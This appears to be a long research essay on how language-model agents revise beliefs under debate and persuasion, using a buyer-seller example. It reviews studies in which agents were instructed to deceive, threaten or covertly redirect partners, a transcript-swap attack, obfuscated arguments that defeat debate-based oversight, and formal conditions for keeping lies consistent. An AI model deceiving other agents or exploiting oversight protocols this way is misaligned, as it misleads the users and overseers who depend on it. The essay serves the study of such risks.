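Some of the improvement may come from looking at each character again, which a model could do without a partner. Either way, a protocol that didn't let the models revise their first answers would have kept them at the figures in the middle column.

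## What is lost when agents revise too easily

Wu and colleagues' models solved more logic puzzles when they could change their answers. But an agent that changes its answers too readily will also give up correct ones, and other agents may adopt its errors. To judge whether an agent revises too easily, we need a standard for how much it should change its opinions.

### How much movement the evidence can justify

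Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive such a standard for a Bayesian, meaning an agent that updates its probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants. Suppose an agent states the probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for the same claim over a dialogue. Its belief movement is the sum of the squared changes. Its uncertainty at any point is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and zero when the agent is certain. For a Bayesian,

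expected sum of (*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁)² = expected value of *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ).

On average, a Bayesian's opinion moves only as much as its uncertainty falls. A Bayesian can't expect its own probability to rise or fall, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have reason to be more confident today. The average of the next probability *p*′ therefore equals the current *p*, so the expected squared change and the expected fall in uncertainty both equal E[*p*′²] − *p*².

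Suppose a seller's agent states the probability that a part will arrive by Friday as 0.5, then 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 again. Its movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.81. Its uncertainty, p(1 − p), has fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. A Bayesian agent that starts at 0.5 can't average more than 0.25 of movement, because its average movement equals the average fall in its uncertainty, which starts at 0.25.

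A single dialogue like this proves nothing, because the result is about the average over many dialogues. Suppose a Bayesian agent starts at 0.5 and receives up to three reports from a courier. The first report moves it to 0.8 or 0.2. Each later report has a 3/4 chance of making the agent certain of the outcome it considers likelier and a 1/4 chance of switching it between 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows what happens after a first move to 0.8. The results after a first move to 0.2 are symmetrical.

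| Probabilities stated | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 12/16 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 3/16 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.24 |

This agent reasons perfectly and still produces an erratic record in one dialogue out of 16. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis similarly concluded that almost any single conversation could come from rational speakers. The belief-movement test can support stronger conclusions because it pools many dialogues. If a seller's agent averaged 0.81 over several hundred dialogues, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

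The buyer has to choose the dialogues fairly, since a sample of those that ended in a dispute would make almost any agent look erratic. The agent's starting probabilities must also be right on average. Suppose an agent gives each part a 0.9 probability of arriving on time when only half do, and then learns the truth at once. Its movement averages 0.41 while its uncertainty falls by 0.09, even though it revised correctly and only its first estimate was wrong.

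For a single change from *p* to *p* + Δ, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (1 − 2*p*)Δ. This difference is positive when the agent moves back towards 0.5 and negative when it moves further away. So an agent that keeps retreating from opinions it stated confidently fails the test through excess movement.

### Models that reason alone

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied a closely related test to language models. They used a regression to measure how well a model's belief *b* predicts its next change of belief:

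Δ*b* = β₁*b* + β₀ + error.

The score is the slope β₁, which is zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means that the model's high beliefs tend to rise further and its low ones to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise. If the beliefs average about 0.5, a negative score corresponds to excess movement in Augenblick and Rabin's test.

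Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated the model's belief at each step. These estimates were used to score how much the change in a belief depends on its current level. At a score of 0.1, the change per step is 0.06 higher for a belief of 0.8 than for a belief of 0.2. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts.

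When two copies of a model debated forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were negative, but none was clearly different from zero. These results give little sign of excessive revision. However, He, Shirado and colleagues studied how models respond to their own reasoning and left responses to new outside evidence for later work. Models behave differently when someone asks them to reconsider or tells them what other agents think.

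### Changes that need no partner

An agent that switches to its partner's answer might have switched even without seeing that answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions independently. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

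The copies changed 37 percent of their answers without seeing anyone else's, 47 percent when they saw the others' answers, and 51 percent when they also saw the reasoning. Without the first condition, an observer might have attributed all the changes in the other two to the influence of other agents.

The researchers counted a change as strict conformity only if a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted another copy's answer after seeing it. This happened in 29 percent of the cases where the copy had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. That figure probably includes some chance changes, because on another benchmark, identical calls to the model gave different answers in 22 percent of comparisons. A copy that kept its answer once might not have done so again.

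| What preceded the change | Changes | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the other answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing the reasoning too | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Each row leaves out the cases counted in the rows above it. Reconsidering alone corrected far more answers than it spoiled. Changes that appeared only after a copy read the others' reasoning spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected.

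Conformity can help only if somebody has the right answer. Of the copies that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49 percent had no correct partner. When a correct partner was available, copies adopted correct answers more readily than wrong ones. But when the researchers chose the four answers a copy saw, it ended up correct in only 14 percent of cases with one correct partner, compared with 89 percent with three.

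The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. In a separate test, asking GPT-4o to answer again changed 9 percent of its answers, while asking it to reconsider changed 17 percent. The differences between models are even larger. On the main benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. A buyer's agent that asks "Are you sure?" could therefore get a different answer even though the seller's agent has learned nothing. The buyer's agent would do better to ask what evidence supports the first answer.

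### Persuasive reasons and later explanations

Hao and colleagues also tested what makes a wrong answer persuasive. They gave a model a correct starting answer and one message from a partner that favoured a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| The partner's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
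| The answer, with a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer, with general text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer, with a plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had looked easy to mislead, so these rates don't describe ordinary debates. The messages also differed in length. Still, all three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a plausible argument. Adding empty text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to do so.

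A model may change its mind before it writes its explanation for the change. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among three copies of the same model, repeating the setup with three small open-weight models. For turns in which a copy had changed its answer, the study removed the reasoning written in that turn and forced the copy to answer immediately. It compared these copies with others that had reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone's messages.

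| Model | Forced answer matched the later one, after debate | Same, after reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the changes made in debate, the model already favoured its new answer before it wrote any reasoning. Much of that reasoning probably justified a choice it had already made. But the model had read its partners' arguments by then and they may have convinced it, so the early choice doesn't show that it merely conformed.

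One test of this removed either the answers or the reasoning from the partners' messages. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answers alone multiplied the probability of the partner's answer, relative to the model's own, by about 1.8, while the reasoning alone multiplied it by about 3.7. The arguments a model reads therefore seem to matter more than the ones it then writes. Anyone who wants to know why an agent changed its mind should look at the messages it received as well as its explanation.

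The models also responded to unverified descriptions of their partner. Describing the partner's track record as strong rather than poor multiplied the relative probability of its answer by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Calling the partner a professor rather than a member of the public multiplied that probability by 1.0 to 2.2. Track record is the more sensible guide, but a dishonest agent can claim a good one as easily as a title.

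Batra and colleagues also swapped the labels on two messages, so that a partner's text appeared as the model's own earlier answer. This multiplied the relative probability of the answer in that text by 2 to 4, while moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. An agent should therefore keep its own copy of what it has said, because a partner that supplies the transcript could change the agent's position by altering it.

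### Agreement that adds no evidence

When agents adopt each other's answers, their agreement tells an observer less. Batra and colleagues measured how strongly the three copies' successes and failures went together. With a correlation of ρ between them, the copies are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. That is three if their errors are unrelated and one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions that had divided them at first, debating copies were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. Copies that had reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

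Three rounds of debate made the majority answer more accurate than a vote on first answers by about one percentage point for two models and by half a point for the third, though that last gain is uncertain. Debate also made all three copies agree on a wrong answer more often than reconsidering alone did, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. The GPT-4o experiment gave a similar result. Compared with reconsidering alone, exchanging full reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57 percent more tokens.

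Suppose a buyer's agent asks three experts' agents whether a part fits, and all three say yes. If the three have already discussed the question, their agreement may provide little more evidence than one answer would. Asking for their answers before they talk could avoid this, but Qian's debates suggested that models become more certain of an answer once they have stated it. The buyer's agent would therefore do better to collect each agent's evidence first, such as measurements of the part, and ask for conclusions later.

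### Drift and deliberate influence

An agent's position can also shift without a debate, as its context fills with earlier messages and documents. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures such a shift by comparing a model's response to a question *x* with no context and after a context *c*:

*p*(*y* | *x*, no context) → *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*).

The study makes the same comparison for a model's tool use, because a model might keep its stated opinion and still act differently. It distinguishes contexts where another agent tries to change the model's position from ordinary reading and research.

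A designer could use this comparison as a check. If a buyer's agent has come to favour one supplier after a long exchange, a fresh copy could judge the same offers from a short list of verified facts. A different judgement would give the designer a reason to review the exchange, but it wouldn't prove that the first copy was wrong, since that copy may have learned something the list omits.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to change another agent's decision by persuasion, deception or threats. In most of the tests, an agent sought approval for a proposal that its partner had grounds to reject. Approval rose by an average of 31 percentage points when agents were told to deceive, 19 when they were told to persuade and 6 when they were told to threaten. These figures probably overstate the effect of the messages, because the influencing agent could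 try again after a rejection, while comparison runs ended with the first decision.

The researchers also had two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. Without undue influence, the first agent got its preferred time in 2.7 percent of runs.

| Instruction to the first agent | Got its preferred time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
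| Threaten | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Persuasion and threats often led to deadlock, but deception usually produced a deal. In another test, two agents shared a research project, and one had a hidden instruction to redirect the other's work. The instruction raised by 21 percentage points the share of runs in which the partner changed direction.

The agents under pressure recognised threats fairly well. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the pressure in 80 percent of cases. They had more trouble with claims they couldn't check, and sometimes repeated them as fact. Even agents told to persuade honestly made a false claim in 57 percent of approval runs. When Smith and colleagues excluded those runs, persuasion still had a similar effect, about 18 points, so an agent can also yield to an argument that contains no detected falsehood.

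### Training agents to resist and to accept

Training agents to hold their ground is an obvious remedy, but it can go wrong, as Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) showed in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, producing a tree of conversations. A reply earned one point if it gave the correct answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply at each branch.

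Some models were trained only on examples where they should resist a wrong answer, some only on examples where they should accept a correction, and some on equal numbers of both, which is called persuasion-balanced training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples for two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Training | 8B, partner wrong | 8B, partner right | 70B, partner wrong | 70B, partner right |
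|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

One-sided training overcorrects because a model can do well on it without judging the argument. If every example rewards resistance, the model can score perfectly by always disagreeing. The smaller model learned to keep correct answers but also rejected most corrections. Based on these figures, resist-only training would have improved its overall accuracy only if its partner were wrong in more than 59 percent of cases. The larger model did worse in both columns, and in some training runs it began refusing to answer questions.

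A test that contains only wrong arguments can hide this damage. On a benchmark of attempts to misinform a model, the 70B model accepted 61 percent of false claims without training, 23 percent after balanced training and 15 percent after resist-only training, so the most stubborn version scored best.

Balanced training also made teams less dependent on which model answered first. When the untrained 70B model worked with the 8B model, their average accuracy after discussion was about 75 percent if the smaller model answered first and 69 percent if the larger one did. The model that answers first is also the first to receive the other's answer, so when the larger model went first, the smaller one could mislead it early. After balanced training of the larger model, the two figures were about 75 and 73 percent.

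Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then found that whether a trained model changed its answer depended mainly on the probabilities it assigned to its original answer and the alternative. Relying on these probabilities works for trivia, where a model may recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce. It would help a buyer's agent much less in deciding whether a seller has a part on the shelf, because the agent has no stored knowledge that makes one answer more plausible.

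Instructions have the same limits as training. Hao and colleagues used a prompt to encourage independence in the copies that seemed most likely to adopt another's answer. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy didn't detectably improve. Accuracy rose by about 15 points only when the researchers used the answer key to select copies that were already correct, and nobody has an answer key in an actual dispute.

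### Written beliefs and degrees of open-mindedness

Designers can also write an agent's beliefs into its prompt and tell it how readily to change them. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave each agent a "belief box", a list of statements with strengths from 1 to 5. They also set the agent's open-mindedness on a scale of 1 to 5. Their model of revision is

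new strength = old strength + λ × force of the argument,

where λ runs from 0 for a closed mind to 1 for a fully open one. If an argument has a force of −3, an agent with a belief of strength 5 drops to 4.4 at λ = 0.2 and to 2 at λ = 1. The language model estimated the new strength itself, so the equation describes the intended behaviour and doesn't enforce it.

Agents with higher open-mindedness changed their beliefs more often, both towards the position that human judges had preferred and away from it. The likely reason is that λ in the equation multiplies the force of every argument, sound or unsound. A designer who lowers λ to protect an agent from manipulation also makes the agent slower to accept corrections.

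The effect of being outnumbered was less clear. Bilgin and colleagues had a fully open-minded agent defend the correct answer, or the preferred view in an ethics case, against one or more opponents. They concluded that larger groups have more influence, but their figures mostly don't support this. The table shows how often the agent changed its belief.

| Model | Factual questions, 1 opponent | Factual questions, 3 opponents | Ethics cases, 1 opponent | Ethics cases, 4 opponents |
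|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Only Phi-4 on the ethics cases yielded clearly more often to a larger group. The main advantage of a belief box is that a designer can read it. Agents often kept their position in the early rounds while its recorded strength fell from 5 or 4 to 2 or 1, and most changes of belief happened once it was that low. A supervisor could notice the decline and check the arguments before the agent commits to a different purchase.

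### Requiring reasons that someone can check

A protocol could require a reason for every revision, as Krabbe does for presumptions. This would stop an agent from changing its answer merely because somebody asked again, but not because somebody told it a plausible falsehood, which was the most effective way to mislead all three models in tests by Hao and colleagues. Agents can also invent reasons for refusing to revise. In one example from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, a model trained only to resist persuasion wrongly denied that Martin Peters had scored in the 1966 World Cup final. When its partner cited the official match report, it claimed that the goal was an own goal by a German player.

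The value of the rule therefore depends on the check. Suppose a partner disputes 100 answers from a buyer's agent, and in each case only one of the two is right. Without checks, the agent accepts 90 percent of the correct challenges and 80 percent of the wrong ones, because both come with plausible reasons. With a check, it would reject three quarters of the wrong challenges it would otherwise have accepted, but also a tenth of the correct ones.

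| Partner is right in | Net change in correct answers, reasons only | Net change, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 cases | +22 | +41 |
| 40 of 100 cases | −12 | +20 |

If the partner is usually wrong, a buyer's agent that revises whenever the partner gives a reason does worse than one that never listens. Listening becomes worthwhile if the agent also runs a check before revising, even an imperfect one.

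How an agent can check a reason for revising depends on the reason. If the seller's agent says a part won't fit because the machine's shaft is 12 millimetres wide, the buyer's agent can look up the shaft's width. If the seller's agent says other customers have complained, only the seller may have the records. The buyer's agent could note the complaints as unverified and keep its first choice until it sees evidence, or at least until the order is due. Checks take time, so it makes sense to spend more time on those that could change an expensive decision.

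A protocol can record the old and new probabilities for each revision, along with the reason and the result of any check. The buyer could then see whether its agent later takes back unchecked revisions more often than checked ones. If it does, the buyer should tighten the rule for revising on unchecked reasons and leave the agent free to revise on verified evidence.

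## Consistency as a test of honesty, and how it is exploited

A buyer's agent that can't verify a seller's answers can still compare them with each other. In the dialogues described so far, this has been a weak test of honesty, because honest agents contradict themselves too. But computer scientists have designed a kind of proof in which an honest party never has to contradict itself, so a questioner can reject anyone at the first contradiction without rejecting an honest party.

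### Two provers who cannot talk

In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson proposed that a verifier question two provers who can't communicate during the test. *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues, 2020) compares this to police interrogating suspects in separate rooms. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes a version based on a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The provers claim they can colour the points with a given number of colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

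In each round, the verifier sends one point to each prover, and each answers with a colour. Their colours must match if they get the same point and differ if they get the two ends of a line. When a valid colouring exists, the provers can agree on it beforehand and pass every round.

Suppose the provers claim that they can colour the corners of a triangle with two colours so that no two corners match, which is impossible. The verifier picks one of six questions at random. In three of them, it asks both provers for the colour of the same corner. In the other three, it asks each prover for the colour of a different end of the same side.

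| What the provers do | When they fail | Chance of passing a round |
|---|---|---|
| Both call corner 1 red, corner 2 blue and corner 3 red | The first prover gets corner 3 and the second gets corner 1 | 5/6 |
| The same, but the first prover calls corner 3 blue | Both get corner 3 | 5/6 |
| The first prover always says red and the second always says blue | Both get the same corner | 1/2 |

The last row shows why the verifier has to ask both provers about the same corner. If it asked only about sides, two provers with incompatible stories would pass every time.

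When no valid colouring exists, some pair of questions will break any strategy, as *On the Quantum Chromatic Gap* (2025) notes. If a graph has *V* points and *E* lines, dishonest provers pass one round with probability at most 1 − 1/(*V* + *E*). Their chance of passing *k* independent rounds is therefore at most

(1 − 1/(*V* + *E*))ᵏ.

For the triangle, this is 5/6 after one round and about 1 percent after 25.

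Alikhani and colleagues ran a related test with a graph of 588 points and 1,097 lines. They placed the provers 60 metres apart and gave them less time to answer than light takes to travel between them, so neither could learn the other's question in time. In four fifths of the rounds, the researchers only checked whether the provers' answers agreed. After about half a million rounds, which took roughly a second, the chance that dishonest provers would pass was at most e⁻¹⁰⁰.

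These guarantees can fail if the provers share entangled particles, which let them coordinate their answers better than any prior agreement would, even though they send no messages. Cleve and colleagues show that such provers could pass a round on the triangle 93 percent of the time instead of 83. They also describe a graph of 32,768 points that nobody can colour with 16 colours, although entangled provers would pass the test every time. For ordinary software agents, a hidden message channel is a more likely problem.

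### What the colouring test takes for granted

The verifier can be so strict because the graph doesn't change during the test, honest provers know their whole colouring before the test starts, and nothing they hear gives them a reason to revise it.

Consistency can fail as a test of honesty in a purchase. If a buyer's agent asks two of a seller's agents about the stock of the same part, their honest answers can differ because a unit was sold between the two questions, one agent used an old copy of the database, or one had news of a recount.

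Such disagreements add up over many rounds, so the buyer's agent should tolerate a few. Suppose honest agents give conflicting answers in 2 percent of rounds, and the buyer's agent asks 100 questions and rejects the agents at the eighth contradiction. Honest agents would then fail about once in 1,000 tests. Liars who contradict each other in a sixth of rounds, as in the triangle, would pass about four times in 1,000. This assumes that errors are independent, so an outdated database that affects every answer could still make an honest seller fail.

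A purchase also has nothing like the lines in the graph for the buyer's agent to check answers against. Asking both provers about the same point only makes them give consistent answers, which the verifier then tests against a graph it can see. Two seller's agents that read the same false entry will agree perfectly, and the buyer's agent will learn only that their answers have a common source.

Agreement is even weaker evidence if the agents have heard each other. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports a test on 141 mathematics items in which panels of language models were unanimous 73.8 percent of the time before debating and 97.2 percent after one round. The number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

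### Questioning an earlier copy

Software lets us question an agent separately from its later self. *Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed this idea at OpenAI in late 2019 while studying debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their human judges. In their experiments, two people debated a physics problem, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who didn't know the subject.

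The dishonest debaters often won by using a word in two senses. In one problem, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
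| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument. But if the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, the debater could say it meant the ice alone. If the opponent attacked the conclusion about spilling, the debater could say it meant the ice and the air. Pointing out the switch took more space than the debaters had, and judges found it hard to follow.

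Barnes and colleagues propose a remedy called cross-examination, in which a copy of a debater is saved as soon as it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy what "the iceberg" meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it consistently gives one meaning, the opponent attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the inconsistency.

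The copy serves the same purpose as the second prover. In complexity theory, cross-examination lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle problems in NEXP, the same class that two separated provers can handle. Without cross-examination, debate can settle only problems in PSPACE, those a computer can solve with limited memory.

The rules let a debater ask its question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This helps expose an evasive opponent, but it puts an honest one that sometimes makes mistakes at a disadvantage. If each answer has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, at least one of ten will be wrong 18 percent of the time, and a dishonest questioner would show the judge that one. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer.

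Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the statement in question. The opponent then chooses one meaning for it, and they replay the debate from there. This allows a kind of revision without letting anyone benefit from an ambiguity, but a losing debater could keep going back, so the method depends on good faith.

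A buyer's agent could ask to question a copy of the seller's agent that has seen only the messages up to 10:00. But the seller would probably be running that copy and could show it the later messages, so the test would need a neutral host to save and run the copies.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Cross-examination works against debaters that change their story. *Debate update*, a follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, found that a dishonest debater could hide a mistake in a very long argument without using ambiguity. They called these obfuscated arguments.

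Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number. A primality test shows that it has prime factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If it challenges one, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and repeats the argument.

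Questioning a copy doesn't help, because every copy gives the same clear answers. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 50 at random will find the flaw only 5 percent of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees 50 correct steps and an opponent who insists that there must be an error somewhere, just as the judge would if the argument were honest.

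Barnes and Christiano doubted that the example with prime factors would cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They worried more about their physics debates, where they could build such arguments for every question they had studied. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and repeats this for each new claim. A seller's agent could use this method to argue that a part fits a machine, citing several hundred measurements of which all but one are correct.

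They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is short enough or because its conclusion would fail only if it contained many errors. Later work has built on the second possibility.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

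Suppose the prover's argument needs ten claims to be true and one is false, but neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and still deny that all ten are, just as an author can believe each claim in a book and still admit in the preface that it contains mistakes. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

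The protocol's drawback is that it rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each of those claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. A July 2026 version corrects the error.

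Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the estimator with an opponent that can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or pick one of the smaller claims to debate further. In their example, a field has 99 papers, and a claim is true if most of the correct ones support it. Suppose the claim is false.

| The prover says that | At least this many must be false | Chance that a random check finds a false one |
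|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support the claim | 17 of the 66 | About 1 in 4 |
| 50 papers support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 1 in 50 |

The opponent can object to the argument from 50 papers without finding an error in it. To challenge the argument from 66 papers, it picks one at random. If the prover has to defend that paper with another argument of the same kind, and so on for three levels, the opponent reaches a false claim at least once in 4³ = 64 attempts on average. About 190 attempts would give it a 95 percent chance of finding one, whereas checking every claim would mean going through nearly a million.

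Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgments as answers from a black box. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests how language models behave under these rules.

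A buyer's agent could borrow the idea by asking for reasons that would still hold if they contained a mistake. "The part fits because it passed four separate tests, and any two would be enough" is easier to check than a chain of 200 measurements. This requirement doesn't depend on whether the seller's agent has ever changed its answer.

### Keeping a lie consistent

A liar in an ordinary dialogue has an easier job than the provers, because it can usually choose a story that the questioner has no means of checking. Sklar and colleagues give formal conditions for such a lie, using their set *J* of invented justifications. Let Acc(*X*) be the statements for which an agent can build an acceptable argument from a set *X*. A seller's agent with beliefs Σ can lie to a buyer's agent *B* by asserting *q* if

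¬*q* ∈ Acc(Σ ∪ CS(*B*)) and
*q* ∈ Acc(Σ ∪ CS(*B*) ∪ *J*).

Suppose the database lists no parts, and *q* is "the part is in stock". If *J* contains "a delivery arrived this morning" and "the database is a day behind", the agent can answer a challenge from the buyer's agent.

A lying agent has to remember what it has told each listener. Sklar and colleagues therefore give the agent a separate set of lies for each listener. A lie stays in the set from when the agent first tells it until the agent retracts it. During that time the agent has to avoid contradicting the lie, even with a true statement that would otherwise be useful. Each challenge may also require the agent to invent more. An agent that has made up a delivery may have to say which courier brought it and who signed for it.

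A person might lose track of such details, but software can store thousands of them. Sklar and colleagues add that inventing a justification is generally no harder computationally than finding an acceptable argument for something true. So a buyer's agent shouldn't count on questioning a liar until it slips up. It has a better chance of catching the lie by checking records that the seller doesn't control, such as the courier's, which do for the buyer what the lines in the graph do for the verifier.

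Listeners can also compare what they were told. Suppose a seller's agent tells five buyers that it has plenty of parts and tells five others, who are haggling, that it has only one left. That makes 25 pairs of buyers with conflicting stories. If each pair has a 2 percent chance of comparing stories, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. With ten buyers on each side, there are 100 pairs, and the chance rises to 87 percent.

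Sklar and colleagues point out that an agent can avoid detection by telling everyone the same lie. Comparing answers therefore catches only liars who adapt their lies to the listener. It can also make an honest agent look guilty, because its answers will differ if one buyer asks before the last part is sold and another asks afterwards.

Careful liars, such as the saboteur in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, therefore pass consistency checks. An honest agent that reports every new stock count may well contradict itself more often than such a liar.

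### Traps for honest parties

Strict rules also give a manipulator a reason to draw someone into a contradiction. *Dynamics of Public Commitments in Dialogue* (Venant and Asher, 2015) describes conversations in which nobody expects to learn anything. Someone asks "Did you eat all of my cookies?" knowing that the other person did and may not admit it. The asker wants an answer on record, either a confession or a statement to use against that person later. In a debate, a speaker may similarly try to get the opponent to commit to a contradiction.

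Suppose a seller's agent asks early on whether fast delivery is the buyer's main concern. The buyer's agent says yes, since agreeing seems harmless. Later the seller's agent offers express delivery for an extra 40 euros, and the buyer's agent chooses the standard service. The seller's agent objects that this contradicts the earlier answer. If the protocol doesn't allow the buyer's agent to withdraw that concession, it must pay the 40 euros or break the rules.

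The more questions a party answers, the more pairs of statements its opponent can search for a contradiction. Ten statements form 45 pairs, and 40 statements form 780. If each pair had a 0.5 percent chance of conflicting by accident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict would be 20 percent with 10 statements and 98 percent with 40.

A speaker can create a contradiction in someone else's record. In one of Venant and Asher's examples, a man remarks that the shop will be closed by the time he gets back from his piano lesson, and that there is no more beer. His companion replies that she isn't going to get him any, and he says he never asked her to. In their first formal model, his denial makes her commitments inconsistent, although she only responded to what he seemed to mean. Venant and Asher attribute this to the model's assumption that both parties always share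 one record of who has committed to what, and they offer a second model that handles disputes better.

### Small commitments and larger ones

People can fall into commitment traps even when no rule binds them. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had researchers ask Californian residents to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign in front of their homes. About 17 percent of the residents agreed when this was the first request. Among those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a very small sign about safe driving, 76 percent agreed to the large one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

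Later studies mostly found a much weaker effect. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the first 15 years of research and found that the average effect was small. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or an opposite one.

The evidence is better for low-balling, where someone obtains an agreement first and reveals a drawback afterwards. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1978) invited students to take part in an experiment that started at seven in the morning. Of the students who heard the time before deciding, 31 percent agreed, compared with 56 percent of those who heard it only after saying yes and could still change their minds. Burger and Caputo pooled the research on low-balling in 2015 and found a reliable effect.

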